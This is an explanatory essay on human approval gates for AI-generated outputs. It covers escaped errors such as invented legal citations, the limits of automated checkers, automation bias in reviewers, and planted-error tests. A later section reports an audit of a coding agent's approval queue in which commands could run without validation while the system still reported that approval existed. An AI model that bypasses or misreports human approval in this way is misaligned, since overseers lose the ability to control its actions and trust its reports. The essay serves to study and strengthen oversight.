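# Human approval gates for machine-generated knowledge: what they guarantee and how much review they need

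## What an approval gate is and how it works with automated checks

An approval gate is a step in a workflow that prevents anyone from using a machine-generated item until a named person accepts it. The item, called the output from here on, may be a factual claim, a report, a database entry, a change to a program or a mathematical proof. People used gates long before AI, such as when an editor had to approve an article before it went to print. Language models now produce drafts with very little effort, but reviewing a draft takes as much of a qualified person's attention as it always did. Designers therefore often add an automated checker, which is software that tests the output before or while the person reads it.

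*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US supercomputing centre whose support assistant answers users' questions from an indexed set of guides. If a user asks how to run a job on Aurora, one of the centre's machines, and gets a poor answer, software reviews the log. It checks whether the passages the assistant retrieved were enough to answer the question, and whether the information was anywhere in the guides. If neither is true, the guides have a gap, and a program drafts the missing passage.

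A review step rejects that draft or turns it into a pull request, a formal proposal to change a shared set of files. The software's own account cannot merge the request; only the files' listed owners can approve it. Merging triggers a fresh indexing of the guides, after which the assistant can use the new passage to answer anyone who asks. Jiang and colleagues report that the owners have not yet approved any of the proposed changes and that the re-indexing has never run.

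A comparable pipeline at Meta does cover every stage. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks for the causes of outages using written diagnostic procedures. When a reviewed incident exposes a gap in those procedures, an update must pass a replay and quality checks and get its owner's approval before later investigations can rely on it. The agent identifies the exact root cause in only 45 percent of scored cases, so Meta has reason to be careful. A registry records which version of each procedure an investigation used, so engineers can trace a bad update and roll it back. An output therefore goes through generation, automated checks, a human decision, use and, sometimes, correction.

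### Errors that get through

Correction matters because approval gates let some errors through. An escaped error is a wrong output that someone approved and others then used. For example, on April 9, 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion, drafted with the help of AI tools, in a bankruptcy case. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, the motion cited invented cases and misquoted real authorities. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that staff had not followed the firm's policies on AI use and that a secondary review had missed the invented citations.

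The opposing law firm caught some of the mistakes and pointed them out in a public filing. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the judge on April 18, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026), and filed a corrected version. The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports that the firm also checked its other filings in the case and found no more mistakes. Such mistakes are more likely to be caught and corrected in litigation than in a software guide, because opposing counsel has a strong motive to read closely.

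Errors also spread to work that builds on them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, and it withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Version records like Meta's are useful in practice because whoever corrects an output needs to know what else has used it.

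Escaped errors are hard to count because the people who run a gate see only the errors they stop. Naito (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *Flow-by-Flow*. For example, if 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewer's detection rate (the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches) is 80 percent, the reviewer stops 40 errors and lets 10 through. Assuming the reviewer rejects no correct outputs, 10 of the 960 approved outputs are wrong, a residual error rate of about 1 percent. If the reviewer tires and the detection rate falls to 50 percent, the residual error rate rises to about 2.6 percent. The log would then contain 25 catches instead of 40, but better drafts could produce the same drop.

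Naito also measures review load as the number of outputs in a period multiplied by the time each one takes to review. This load has to fit within review capacity, the hours qualified reviewers have available in that period. A thousand drafts a month at six minutes each come to 100 hours. A team with 60 hours will leave some drafts unread or read all of them too quickly, and the detection rate falls either way.

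### Approval, monitoring and audit

An approval gate is one of several ways for a person to oversee a machine's work. People in the field say the person is "in the loop" when the output needs approval before use, and "on the loop" when the system goes ahead while the person monitors it and can intervene. In an audit, the person reviews outputs after use. These arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. The output waits at a gate but goes ahead under monitoring, and by the time of an audit somebody may have relied on it for weeks.

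Argonne uses two of these arrangements side by side. A question typed into the web chat gets an immediate answer without staff approval, and failures are examined later through log analysis. Jiang and colleagues evaluated 2,174 such exchanges. A problem sent by email becomes a support ticket, and the system drafts a reply that staff must approve before it goes out. Chat has no gate because its users expect an immediate reply, not because the centre has judged chat answers to be safer.

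Many review arrangements look like gates but don't stop unapproved work. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, distinguishes inviting comments from requiring acceptance. The system has written criteria for when a section may not proceed, and the manuscript's owner must confirm each section that does. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes the same point about enforcement: an advisory review can record a rejection without preventing the rejected change from running. At Argonne, the missing merge permission prevents this even if nobody remembers the policy, whereas Sullivan & Cromwell had a policy but evidently no such restriction.

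Even an enforced gate can be a rubber stamp, an approval step whose verdict does not depend on whether the output is right. This could happen in the system that *Plant Memory* (2026) describes, which extracts facts about equipment failures from maintenance records. Reviewers see the least certain facts first, each with a snippet of supporting evidence, and verify, correct or reject them. An audit log records who made each decision. But reviewers can also verify in bulk every fact above a chosen confidence score. The log then lists a reviewer's name beside facts they may never have read, and the approval is only as reliable as the score. If the score is a language model's rating of its own output, it may not be very reliable, because Jiang and colleagues cite research that found such ratings to be an unreliable guide to correctness.

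### What automated checks settle

The quality to look for in an automated checker is verification strength, the share of wrong outputs it catches at a stated rate of rejecting good ones. The false-rejection rate matters because a checker that rejects everything catches every error. In a numerical illustration from Gan and Gan (2026), *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, people who have lost their usual automated checker detect 21.5 percent of errors if they may wrongly flag 5 percent of good work, and 50.6 percent if they may flag 20 percent, though their skill is the same in both cases. Automated checkers have the same tradeoff, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-rejection rate.

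Four kinds of automated check are common: language models acting as judges, source and citation checks, software tests, and proof checkers. They are listed from least to most conclusive, judged by how much a pass establishes about the thing tested. The later checks do not necessarily catch a larger share of wrong outputs, because they test narrower things. For example, a citation checker can be nearly always right about whether a document exists and still miss most of the errors in a report.

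A language model can judge almost any text. One used at Argonne compares each claim in an answer with a passage of evidence and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A claim that passes may still be unsupported, because the judge can be wrong. Model judges are known to be swayed by the order in which they see candidates and to favour their own output. Argonne's whole diagnostic pipeline, of which model judgments are one part, matched three experts' reference judgments on 123 of 150 exchanges after tuning, up from 108.

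Model judges can also abstain. *GRACE* (2026), a study of a system that extends a body of knowledge drawn from research papers, compares a model judge with human validators on the same 29 claims. The judge confirmed 10, rejected 6 and abstained on 13, while the humans confirmed 11, rejected 17 and abstained on 1. A cautious judge can therefore leave nearly half the claims for people to decide. There was no answer key, so the comparison cannot show whether the judge or the humans were more accurate.

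Source and citation checks rely on a lookup rather than on opinion. Argonne's version tests whether the file paths, software modules and web addresses in an answer exist, and it separates invented ones from real ones that the indexing process had garbled. Machines should do this job because peer reviewers can miss invented references. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two large computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two probably invented references, despite having passed peer review. The lookup doesn't check whether the source supports the sentence that cites it, or whether the source is itself correct. *A-SAW* (2026) describes a workflow for producing software design documents that divides the work along these lines. Software restricts the drafting agent to names in a registered catalogue and screens for the common mechanical fabrications.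 One architect then examines the reasoning behind the design, and a more senior person or the system's owner judges whether it fits the wider architecture.

Software tests go further because they run the output. Jarmak reports on 1,750 attempts at 50 programming tasks by four models. One model submitted work on every attempt, but only 44 percent of its submissions solved the task under an external test. Without that test, a reviewer would have received a set of submissions that were mostly wrong. However, tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down, and a reviewer looking at a short list of changed lines and passing tests often can't tell whether those cases included the risky one.

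Proof checkers are the strongest kind of automated check. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of its October proofs, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If a proof passes, the theorem follows as written in Lean. A reader who understands both this formal statement and the original problem must still check that the statement means what the mathematicians who posed the problem meant. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

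### Automation bias and the monitoring problem

If an automated checker and a human reviewer each miss one error in ten, together they miss one in a hundred only if their misses are independent. A reviewer who relies on the checker may miss more because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it or to miss what the machine fails to flag. For example, an owner at Argonne who sees that every link in a draft resolves may read the surrounding prose less closely, though a link lookup can't check that prose.

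In the research that Gan and Gan summarise, both experts and novices show a bias towards deferring to the tool, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it. Gan and Gan distinguish this bias from two other weaknesses that need different remedies. A reviewer may have lost track of the current situation, or may no longer have the skill to judge the work unaided. Even a reviewer who is alert, well informed and highly competent can still defer to the tool.

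Concern about people supervising machines long predates language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at chemical plants and similar processes that a computer controls while a human operator watches for trouble. She drew on vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to watch for rare faults, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

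Her deeper objection was that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, using more variables and working faster, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge's argument carries over to approval gates less clearly than people who cite the paper tend to assume. Bainbridge's operator is on the loop, monitoring a process that runs by itself. A reviewer at a gate has to act on each item in turn, usually without time pressure, and so isn't left watching a motionless dial. But faults are still rare, and a reviewer who has approved two hundred sound drafts in a row is in much the same position as the operator filling in the log. The second objection also still applies whenever the output is beyond what the reviewer could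 have produced or checked alone.

### Two questions

The first question for anyone who designs or relies on a gate is what an approval establishes. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion went through a review, and a fact verified in bulk at a factory carries a reviewer's name. In both cases, a record can show that a person accepted the output, but not that the output is right. How much an approval indicates about correctness depends on what the reviewer looked at, how long they had and whether they could have recognised an error.

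The other question is whether human work shrinks as checkers improve. There is a good case that it does, because a stronger checker removes more wrong outputs before anyone reads them, and people can share the work of review. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026), a position paper, gives a hypothetical example in which one senior engineer validates an item once and 99 later developers benefit, in response to the complaint that human validation will hold AI back. It also proposes reserving expert scrutiny for high-stakes knowledge and letting common patterns circulate under the label "unvalidated".

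Naito doubts that this saving will happen. Better models make errors less often but still make some, and they can lead people to submit more outputs. If one fallible system verifies another, the verifier also needs checking. Bainbridge had another reason for doubt, which was that automation removes the easy parts of a job and can make the hard parts harder. Catching an error that a good checker has missed is likely to be one of the hard parts.

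## Choosing what the human approves

A reviewer can vouch only for what they are shown. This may be a whole document, a single claim, an entry in a store that other systems read, a batch of entries, or the rule that generates the entries. Smaller units require more decisions, but each decision is easier to get right. In mathematics, a person may approve only a theorem's formal statement and leave the proof to a proof checker.

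| What the person approves | Cost | Errors they can catch | Errors they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | One long reading | Contradictions, gaps, a weak overall argument | Wrong details in polished text |
| Single claim | A short check for every claim | Statements the evidence doesn't support | Omissions, and accurate claims that mislead together |
| Stored entry | Minutes per entry, plus upkeep | Wrong scope, duplicates, poor fit with existing terms | Missing entries, and bad effects of entries in combination |
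| Batch | One decision for many entries | Errors that recur throughout the batch | Isolated errors outside the sample |
| Generating rule | Design and testing at the start, then very little per entry | Faulty reasoning behind a whole class of entries | Exceptions to the rule |

### An ontology approved entry by entry

In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give unusually full figures for approving entries one at a time. They built a kitchen safety ontology for household robots and tested it in simulation. An ontology is a set of definitions and rules in a formal language that software can reason with, and each statement in it is an axiom. Before the robot acts, a program checks its plan against the axioms. For example, it rejects a plan to switch on a microwave with a metal pot inside.

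A language model drafted the axioms from about 40 safety documents. An expert would ask a question, such as what the rules are for electrical appliances near water. A search program found relevant passages, and the model turned them into a draft axiom and cited the exact source sentences. Software then matched the draft's terms to the existing vocabulary, proposed a place for any new ones, and tested whether the draft contradicted the rest of the ontology. After these checks, an expert compared the axiom with the cited text. If sources conflicted, the experts ranked official standards first, manufacturers' warnings second, and general good practice third, and chose the most cautious rule.

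Three experts judged 124 draft axioms. They accepted 63 (50.8 percent) unchanged, modified 29 (23.4 percent) and rejected 32 (25.8 percent), so 92 axioms entered the ontology. Of the 29 modifications, 21 were minor, such as fixing syntax or replacing "cup" with the ontology's term "Mug". The other eight corrected an axiom's scope. For instance, one kind of draft covered all liquids when the rule should have applied only to flammable ones. The experts rejected drafts that were redundant, irrelevant or named hazards the source text didn't support.

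Better software could probably make the 21 minor corrections, since the software was already supposed to match vocabulary. The scope errors are harder to detect automatically. An axiom about all liquids has valid syntax and may contradict nothing, so somebody has to understand the passage to see that the axiom is too broad.

Checking took about 3.5 minutes per axiom, or a little over seven hours for all 124 drafts. That is 4.7 minutes for each axiom adopted. The whole job took the three experts two working days, which is about 48 hours of expert time if they did nothing else. In that case, most of the time would have gone into other work, such as choosing topics and entering the results, and a designer who plans only for the minutes per draft will underestimate the time needed. Wu and colleagues call the process much faster than writing axioms from scratch, but their audit doesn't time that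 alternative. It also doesn't show how many of the 63 untouched drafts were wrong, because it involved no planted errors and no second reading.

Entry-by-entry review also can't reveal a rule that nobody drafted. The team wrote 13 more rules by hand to cover common sense that safety documents leave unstated. Including nine axioms about basic actions, the finished ontology had 114 entries.

### Documents, claims and batches

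Approving a whole document makes sense when reviewers need to judge how its parts fit together. In the industrial trial of *A-SAW*, the workflow for software design documents, one type of document had twenty sections, and reviewers approved them all at once. The machine-written documents scored 100 percent for completeness and 93 percent for consistency, but the scoring didn't cover whether the design was sound. Of the 13 practitioners interviewed, 11 rejected any output that no person had reviewed, but one warned that such polished output might lead reviewers to skip the review. The study recommends concentrating review on the parts where the agent had to infer something that wasn't in its files, which reviewers can do while still approving the document as a whole.

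*Paper Pilot*, the system for drafting scientific manuscripts, has the manuscript's owner review individual claims. A model splits each section into claims and labels each one as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information. It then matches each claim to a citation, a data file or other evidence, and the owner accepts, rewrites or rejects it. An unsupported number is much easier to notice in such a list than in a well-written paragraph. But the model may overlook a claim, so the owner still has to read the section to confirm that the list is complete. The list also doesn't reveal what a report omits, such as a sixth study that contradicts the five it describes accurately.

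Batches take the least effort to review of these units, and are the easiest to approve without real scrutiny. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 entries from a batch of 500, ten of which are wrong. About two times in three, the sample will contain no wrong entry, and the reviewer will approve all ten errors. The reviewer is much more likely to catch errors that have a common cause. If the software has confused two units of measurement throughout, almost any sample will show it, and the reviewer can send back the whole batch.

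### Approving the rule that generates entries

UniProt, a public database of proteins and their functions, has long had people approve rules rather than each entry when there are too many entries to read. Experienced curators devise the rules and test them on data from expert-annotated entries (UniProt, 2015). Software then applies the rules to entries that no expert has reviewed.

In HAMAP, one of the rule collections that UniProt merged into this system, each rule lists the name it assigns to a protein, the range of organisms it covers, the entries that served as its templates, and the sequence pattern that triggers it. A curator can use this information to consider whether the range is too wide or whether anyone has actually studied the template proteins. But the curator can't tell from the rule which occasional protein fits the pattern but has a different function.

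Reviewing rules instead of individual predictions can save a great deal of curator time, but one bad rule could put thousands of wrong statements into the database. In *UniProt*, Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) describe an update to a separate system that generates rules automatically. The update produced 9,141 new rules, which made about 119.6 million predictions, an average of about 13,000 per rule. If a curator spent a full working day on one such rule, the review would take about two seconds per prediction.

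A person can also accept or reject a generator as a whole. UniProt invited machine-learning researchers to predict where proteins bind metals and gave them a test set of one million proteins. According to Bateman and colleagues, every set of predictions contained many false positives, which is reason enough to reject a generator without reading every output.

### Labelling entries instead of blocking them

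UniProt publishes entries without waiting for a curator to approve them, and labels them as unreviewed. Software annotates these entries, which make up a section called TrEMBL. In the reviewed section, Swiss-Prot, an expert has added and evaluated the information in each entry. Users can search both sections and see which one an entry belongs to.

The size of the database explains the choice. UniProt (2026) counted 576,073 Swiss-Prot entries in its release of November 4, 2026. In January, UniProt (2026) counted 202,556,314 entries in TrEMBL, but it has since removed many to reduce redundancy. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) examined the database in January for *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* and found that about 141 million entries, including all of Swiss-Prot, were due to stay. On that basis, experts have reviewed roughly one entry in 250, and a strict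 gate would have withheld the rest.

"Reviewed" doesn't mean experimentally confirmed, either. UniProt has protein-level evidence that the protein exists for only 21.2 percent of Swiss-Prot entries. For another 66.9 percent, UniProt infers that the protein exists because it is similar to other proteins. A curator may have judged that inference carefully, but a user who needs laboratory evidence has to check more than the label.

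The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes and their products do, labels each statement, or annotation, with an evidence code. IDA, for example, means a curator inferred the function from a direct assay, and IEA means software assigned it and no curator checked that particular annotation. These codes can affect whether a database keeps an entry. When UniProt decided which unreviewed entries to keep, it made an exception for those with experimental Gene Ontology annotations, according to UniProt (2025).

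Labels help only if people use them, and some people do. *A computational workflow for proteome-wide analysis of sulfur-containing amino acid distribution*, a study of crop proteins, recorded whether each top-ranked protein's entry was reviewed and treated with caution any functions that rested mainly on automated annotation. Software may ignore labels. The program that checks a robot's plan treats every axiom in its ontology as true, so blocking unreviewed axioms is safer than labeling them, because a label would make no difference unless somebody wrote code to act on it.

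*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two in one store and cites Wikipedia as a precedent. Only about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia's articles are "Featured Articles", which must pass a rigorous review. Whether an entry can safely stay in a lower tier depends on how much harm an error in it would do.

Wikidata, the structured database behind much of Wikipedia, used a blocking gate when it imported data from Freebase, a similar database that Google was closing. Its Primary Sources Tool showed candidate statements to volunteer editors, who approved or rejected each one. Reviewing a million statements at ten seconds each would take nearly 2,800 hours.

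Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, also blocks notes that people haven't approved, but approval is by vote. When X opened the system to AI-written notes in 2025, it kept the requirement that people rate a note helpful before it appears, including people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings. This is looser than an approval gate because no named person is responsible for the note. The vote also measures whether people with different views find a note helpful, so a true note can be kept from appearing.

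### When an approved entry is wrong

Errors spread especially easily from a store that feeds new work. In *A-SAW*, approved documents go back into the repository the agent uses to write its next drafts. Liu and colleagues see the same problem in the memories AI agents keep between sessions, where a wrong item persists and spreads, and nothing marks which items a person has checked.

In the kitchen ontology, for example, Wu and colleagues include as general background knowledge that all pots are made of metal. When the software combines this axiom with the rule about metal in microwaves, it will reject a plan to heat soup in a glass pot in a microwave, even though nobody wrote a rule against doing so. If a household with a glass pot complains, a retraction could go as follows.

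1. A developer finds the cause. When the program rejects a plan, it lists the facts that triggered the decision: the microwave is on, the pot is inside, and the pot is metal. The developer traces the last fact to the axiom.
2. The developer suspends that version of the axiom, so that new checks don't use it. Another rule treats an object of unknown material in a running microwave as unsafe, so suspending the axiom doesn't let every pot through.
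3. The developer looks for anything else that relied on it. Rules about conductive objects near live appliances may also have treated glass pots as metal, and the log may hold other plans that the program wrongly rejected.
4. An expert approves a replacement, which might infer metal only for pots that the robot's cameras identify as metal. The approval of the old axiom doesn't carry over.
5. The program checks the affected plans again. The old version stays in the log as withdrawn, with the reason, because a language model could easily draft the same axiom a second time.

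The third step is usually the hardest, and it is only possible if somebody recorded the connections beforehand. UniProt keeps some of these connections. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* describes how each piece of information in a record is linked to the publication, rule or algorithm it came from. If a template protein turned out to have a different function, a curator could go from the template to the rule, and from the rule to the statements it had produced.

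Systems outside the store are easier to overlook. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder measured how UniProt's removals would affect InterPro, a resource that groups proteins into families and other categories. Of 49,674 InterPro entries, 1,351 would lose more than 90 percent of their associated proteins from the main database, and one would lose all 686 of its proteins. UniProt removed these proteins to reduce redundancy, not because they were wrong, but withdrawing faulty entries would affect dependent systems in the same way. If a store deletes bad entries without archiving them, a researcher with an old identifier can't find out what it referred to. UniProt avoids this by keeping the removed sequences in an archive with links to their source records.

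An approval should also record the exact version that the person read. Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Alice, a senior engineer, validates a warning about a way of handling database connections. Six weeks later, her colleague Bob finds a case where the warning doesn't apply and adds an exception. The record now shows two endorsers and one refinement, but Alice has never seen the exception, and a later reader could easily assume that she approved it. *Paper Pilot* reduces this risk by storing the exact wording of each claim with its evidence, approval status, time of approval and revision history. A revision that adds a new result or comparison has to go through the checks again.

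Large stores can't apply this strictly to every change. Between its last two releases, UniProt added 332 sequences to Swiss-Prot and revised the annotations of 506,048 existing entries, nearly nine in ten. Curators are very unlikely to have reread them all. A reasonable compromise is to let software make mechanical changes, such as updating a link, and to require a new approval when an entry's meaning changes.

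An entry's meaning includes the conditions under which it holds. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that a store should keep knowledge with its provenance and applicable context, because most pieces of knowledge aren't true everywhere. If the reviewer of the pot axiom had needed to fill in a scope field, they might have thought of glass.

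### Early and late gates

A person can also approve work in stages. *Paper Pilot* has eight gates: scope, literature, method, evidence, claims, disputed advice from an AI reviewer, each finished section, and final release. The evidence gate, for example, blocks a figure that nobody can trace to its source, and the claims gate blocks a comparison that the results don't support.

The argument for early gates is that later work builds on early mistakes. A weak idea can lead to an invalid method, which can produce unreliable results and then confident claims in the finished paper. If checking a method takes an hour and a bad one would waste twenty, the check saves time overall when it stops a bad method in more than one of every twenty papers. Early rejection is also easier because nobody has yet spent weeks on the work or promised it to a journal.

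But an early gate can only approve a plan, and plans change. *Paper Pilot*'s rules forbid drafting before the owner has chosen a target journal. When its developers used the system to write their own paper, they drafted the title and abstract before choosing a journal and reworked them afterwards. They could do this because the rules are instructions to a language model and its user, and no software enforces them. The exception was harmless and probably sensible, but it suggests that people will work around an early gate that requires decisions they can't yet make. If they later reopen a decision, any approvals that depended on it need to be reviewed again.

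Only a reviewer at a late gate sees the text that readers will rely on, and can catch errors such as an abstract that overstates a sound result. But fixing a serious flaw in the method at that stage means starting again, so the reviewer may feel pressure to let it pass.

There is little evidence yet on how many stages are worth having. *Paper Pilot*'s main experiment gave two OpenAI models four papers each time and asked for a cited review of six subtopics, two of which the papers didn't cover. Under ordinary instructions, the models invented up to 25 percent of their citations and never pointed out the gaps. Under *Paper Pilot*'s drafting rules, they invented none and marked what was missing. But no person approved anything in these 90 drafts, so the result supports the drafting rules, not the eight gates.

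The eight approvals are also not independent checks, because the manuscript's owner gives them all. Someone who misunderstands the method at the third gate will probably still misunderstand it at the eighth. A designer limited to two gates should probably put one at the method, where a late correction takes the most work, and the other at final release, preferably with a different reviewer.

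## Testing whether reviewers and automated checkers catch errors

Once a designer has decided what a person will approve, the next step is to test whether that person would notice an error in it. Some reviews fail however careful the reviewer is, for example because the reviewer doesn't have permission to open a source. These problems are easy to find and worth ruling out first. After that, the most direct way to measure how many errors a reviewer catches is to give them material with known errors and count how many they find.

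### Conditions for a real review

Jarmak takes four conditions from a framework for human oversight by Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer must be able to change what happens, access the evidence, and use their own judgement, and must intend to do the job. The framework has not been validated empirically, but its conditions are specific enough to test. The table below splits them into narrower conditions and adds that the reviewer must be competent and form a view independently of the machine.

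| Condition | How to test it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | Ask the reviewer, using their everyday account, to open the sources behind a sample of outputs | Missing files, refused permissions, or only a summary to go on |
| Competence | Ask the reviewer what an output would affect, what supports it and how to undo it, before showing them the answers | They can't explain what they are approving |
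| Time | Time some complete checks and multiply by the number of outputs waiting | The queue needs more hours than the reviewer has |
| Authority to refuse | Have the reviewer reject an output that other people are waiting for | A manager releases it anyway, or it goes through when a deadline passes |
| An independent view | On a sample, record the reviewer's verdict before and after they see the checker's | They switch to the checker's verdict even when it is wrong |
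| A system that stops without approval | In a copy of the system, reject an output, let a request expire, edit an output after approval, and switch off each component in turn | The output gets used |

Jarmak's own approval queue failed an audit of this kind. The queue held decisions that a coding agent had no authority to make, and nothing should have run until a person agreed. The audit found that some scripts continued when a component they needed was missing, and that commands could run without the validation the queue should have enforced. The system could therefore report that approval existed while an action bypassed the person. Another of Jarmak's safeguards, which required a reproducible failure before an agent could change any code, stopped working when one program was missing from the machine.

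A gate on a knowledge store could fail in the same way if its publishing script publishes even when it can't reach the approval service. The approval screen would still look normal. This test should be run on a copy of the system, because a gate that fails it on the live system will release the rejected output.

The other conditions can also fail without anyone noticing. Jarmak recommends testing reviewers' powers from the reviewers' own accounts, since an administrator may be able to stop things that a reviewer can't. Green (2022), whom Jarmak also cites, compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies assigned to them. If a reviewer has been given a task that people can't perform, replacing the reviewer or asking for more care won't help.

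### The planted-error test

A gate can meet all six conditions and still let most errors through. A planted-error test directly measures how many errors human reviewers and automated checkers miss.

1. Choose the error types. Errors that have escaped before are a good starting point, along with any that would do serious harm. Include omissions as well as false statements.
2. Make the errors, and have a second expert confirm that each one is really an error and that the reviewer could find it with the evidence available.
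3. Collect a set of good outputs and check them just as carefully.
4. Mix both sets into the ordinary queue, in the usual format. Reviewers may know that tests take place, but not which items belong to them. Software must keep the planted errors out of use, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. Record the detection rate and the false-rejection rate. A reviewer who rejects an output for some unrelated reason has not detected the planted error.
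6. Compute an interval for each rate, and report the detection rate for each type of error as well as overall.

Errors that are useful for testing reviewers are hard to create. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers and had to discard the first set because AI models found them too easily. Harder errors often came from deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure.

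It can be hard to delete a fact cleanly when testing whether checkers notice omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and a panel of models confirmed that only 71 had succeeded. In most of the failures, the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Without the panel's check, the test would have penalized checkers for not noticing the absence of facts that were still there.

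The outputs that a test treats as correct need to be checked as carefully as the flawed ones. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. A tester who assumed that such notes were correct would record a false rejection whenever a reviewer caught a real mistake.

A confidence interval shows how much of the result could be due to chance. For *x* catches out of *n* planted errors, a common 95 percent interval, Wilson's, is centred at (*x* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84) and extends on either side by 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96) / (*n* + 3.84). If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 errors, the interval runs from about 60 to 78 percent. If they catch seven of ten, it runs from about 40 to 89 percent, so the true detection rate could easily be below half. The same formula gives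 the interval for false rejections. A reviewer who rejects six of 200 good outputs has a false-rejection rate of 3 percent, with an interval from about 1 to 6 percent.

The formula assumes that the results are independent. If five reviewers read the same 20 documents, the 100 results provide less information than results from 100 different errors would, because all five reviewers may catch the same obvious error. Fox and colleagues allow for a similar problem by resampling whole consultations instead of treating every fact as independent.

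The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of error types. Litvak drew errors evenly from a list of 62 categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of wrong numbers and 30 percent of omissions will catch 60 percent of errors in an even mix of the two, but only 42 percent if four out of five errors are omissions. Planting errors also makes wrong outputs more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual.

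If an automated checker works alongside the reviewer, the tester should test the checker alone, the reviewer alone, and the two together on comparable errors. If each alone misses ten errors in a hundred and the two together miss eight, the second check adds little.

### How many errors people catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four replies contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one got a drug's name wrong and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, for a stomach bug.

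PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians reviewing AI-generated drafts missed, on average, two thirds of the four errors in them. Each error got past at least 13 of the physicians, and only one physician caught all four. Afterwards, 90 percent said the drafts were trustworthy. Four errors are too few to show which kinds physicians tend to miss, but the physicians' confidence was a poor guide to how well they had done.

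Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's would be and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

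Training in the weaknesses of language models doesn't remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and evaluate AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

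The group with ordinary suggestions scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group that received sound advice in only half its cases scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Scores in the other half of that group's cases probably fell by more than this average difference. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

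A tool can also make reviewers more likely to miss errors that it doesn't flag. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small, but an automated checker at an approval gate could easily have the same effect.

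Checking an agent's finished work is closer to what most approval gates require. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its steps and screenshots.

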